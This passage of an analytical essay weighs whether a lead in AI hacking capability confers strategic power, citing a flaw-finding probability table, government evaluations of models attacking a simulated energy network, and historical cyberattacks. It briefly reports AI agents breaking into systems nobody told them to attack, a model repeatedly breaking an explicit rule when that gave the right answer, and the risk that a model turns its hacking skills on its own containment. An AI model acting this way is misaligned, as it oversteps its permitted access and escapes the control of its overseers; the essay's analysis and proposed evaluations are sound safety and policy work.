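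A simple calculation shows why a gap matters even if AI helps defenders in the long run. Suppose a system has 20 flaws. The defender finds and repairs each one with some probability, the attacker independently finds each one with some probability, and the attacker needs a single flaw that the defender missed:

| Attacker finds | Defender finds and repairs | Chance the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
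| 50% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 99% | 18% |
| 99% | 90% | 88% |
| 90% | 99% | 17% |

In the first three rows the two sides are equally good, and the defender gains as both improve. In the last two rows, the leader finds 99 percent of flaws and its rival finds 90 percent. The leader gets into the rival's systems 88 percent of the time, while the rival gets into the leader's only 17 percent of the time. When the rival catches up, the leader's chance drops to 18 percent. The leader's advantage is therefore large but temporary, as long as the rival can install repairs as fast as it finds flaws, which the operator of an old water plant, for example, often cannot do.

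Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in a speech reported in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* that AI exposes weaknesses organisations have tolerated for too long, at a speed and scale once unimaginable. He does not think it has created new kinds of attack. If he is right, ordinary maintenance would stop many AI-enabled attacks, but many organisations still neglect it, even though they have known its value for decades.

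None of the AISI tests described here included human defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15 hours and its fastest more than five, which would give an alert team time to notice strange activity and disconnect the affected computers. But its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had needed 42.6 hours. If the time fell by the same proportion again, the median run would take about five and a half hours and could finish within a single night shift.

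The record of war also supports the sceptics. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian armed forces relied on, but Ukraine kept fighting. Russia later did far more damage to Ukraine's power grid with missiles and drones than it had with cyberattacks. Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. However, people did most of the work in all these cases, and skilled hackers were scarce, so the cases provide little evidence of what a country could do if it could run a million capable AI hackers at once.

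### How the four views read the evidence

People who fear a rival's lead can cite Zero Energy, where one generation of models failed every time and the next succeeded every time. If progress comes in jumps like this, a lead of a few months could briefly give one country an ability that its rival lacks entirely. Aschenbrenner expects hacking tools that cripple an enemy's armed forces, and the trend is in that direction. But ruling a country takes far more than breaking into its networks. To turn nine months of access into lasting power, the leader would have to use that time to disarm its rival or stop it from ever catching up.

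People who worry about preventive attack are alarmed that hidden access to a rival's networks decays. China's access to American infrastructure becomes less useful every time an American company uses a model like Astra to search its own network. China's leaders might then feel that they had to use the access soon or lose it, just as a declining power may prefer to fight early. A cyberattack is also easier to order than a bombing raid, because leaders can hope that nobody will trace it. But a country that can secretly sabotage its rival's AI projects has less need to bomb them.

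People who worry mainly about loss of control are less concerned with which government holds these tools. A model that can break into a hardened network could use the same skills against the computers meant to contain it, and agents have already broken into outside systems that nobody told them to attack. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit rule against reproducing memorised code when breaking it led to the right answer.

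Sceptics can accept all the test results and still doubt that a lead in offensive cyber capability would bring much power. The test networks had no human defenders, Chinese models follow within months, and even a successful attack would leave China's missiles intact. These are better reasons to doubt that a lead would allow conquest than to doubt that it could cause great harm. A blackout can kill people without deciding a war, and missiles don't deter criminal groups from attacking.

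A better experiment could settle much of the dispute. The best American model would attack a realistic copy of a power company from outside, while a professional security team defended it. In half of the trials the defenders would use the same model, and in the other half one that was six months older. The possible results have different implications:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The attacker usually beats defenders with the older model but loses to those with the same one | A lead of months matters a great deal, as the first two views claim |
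| The attacker usually beats both | Everyone is in danger whoever leads, and the spread of open-weight models is the urgent problem |
| The attacker usually loses to both | The sceptics are right about today's models |

AISI plans to partly address this by testing models from outside Zero Energy as well as from inside, and by building networks with active monitoring and real-time response. Most public tests stop when the attacker gets in, so they cannot show whether a blackout would last hours or months. Letting each trial run for weeks, with engineers restoring the power while the model tried to cut it off again, would also help.
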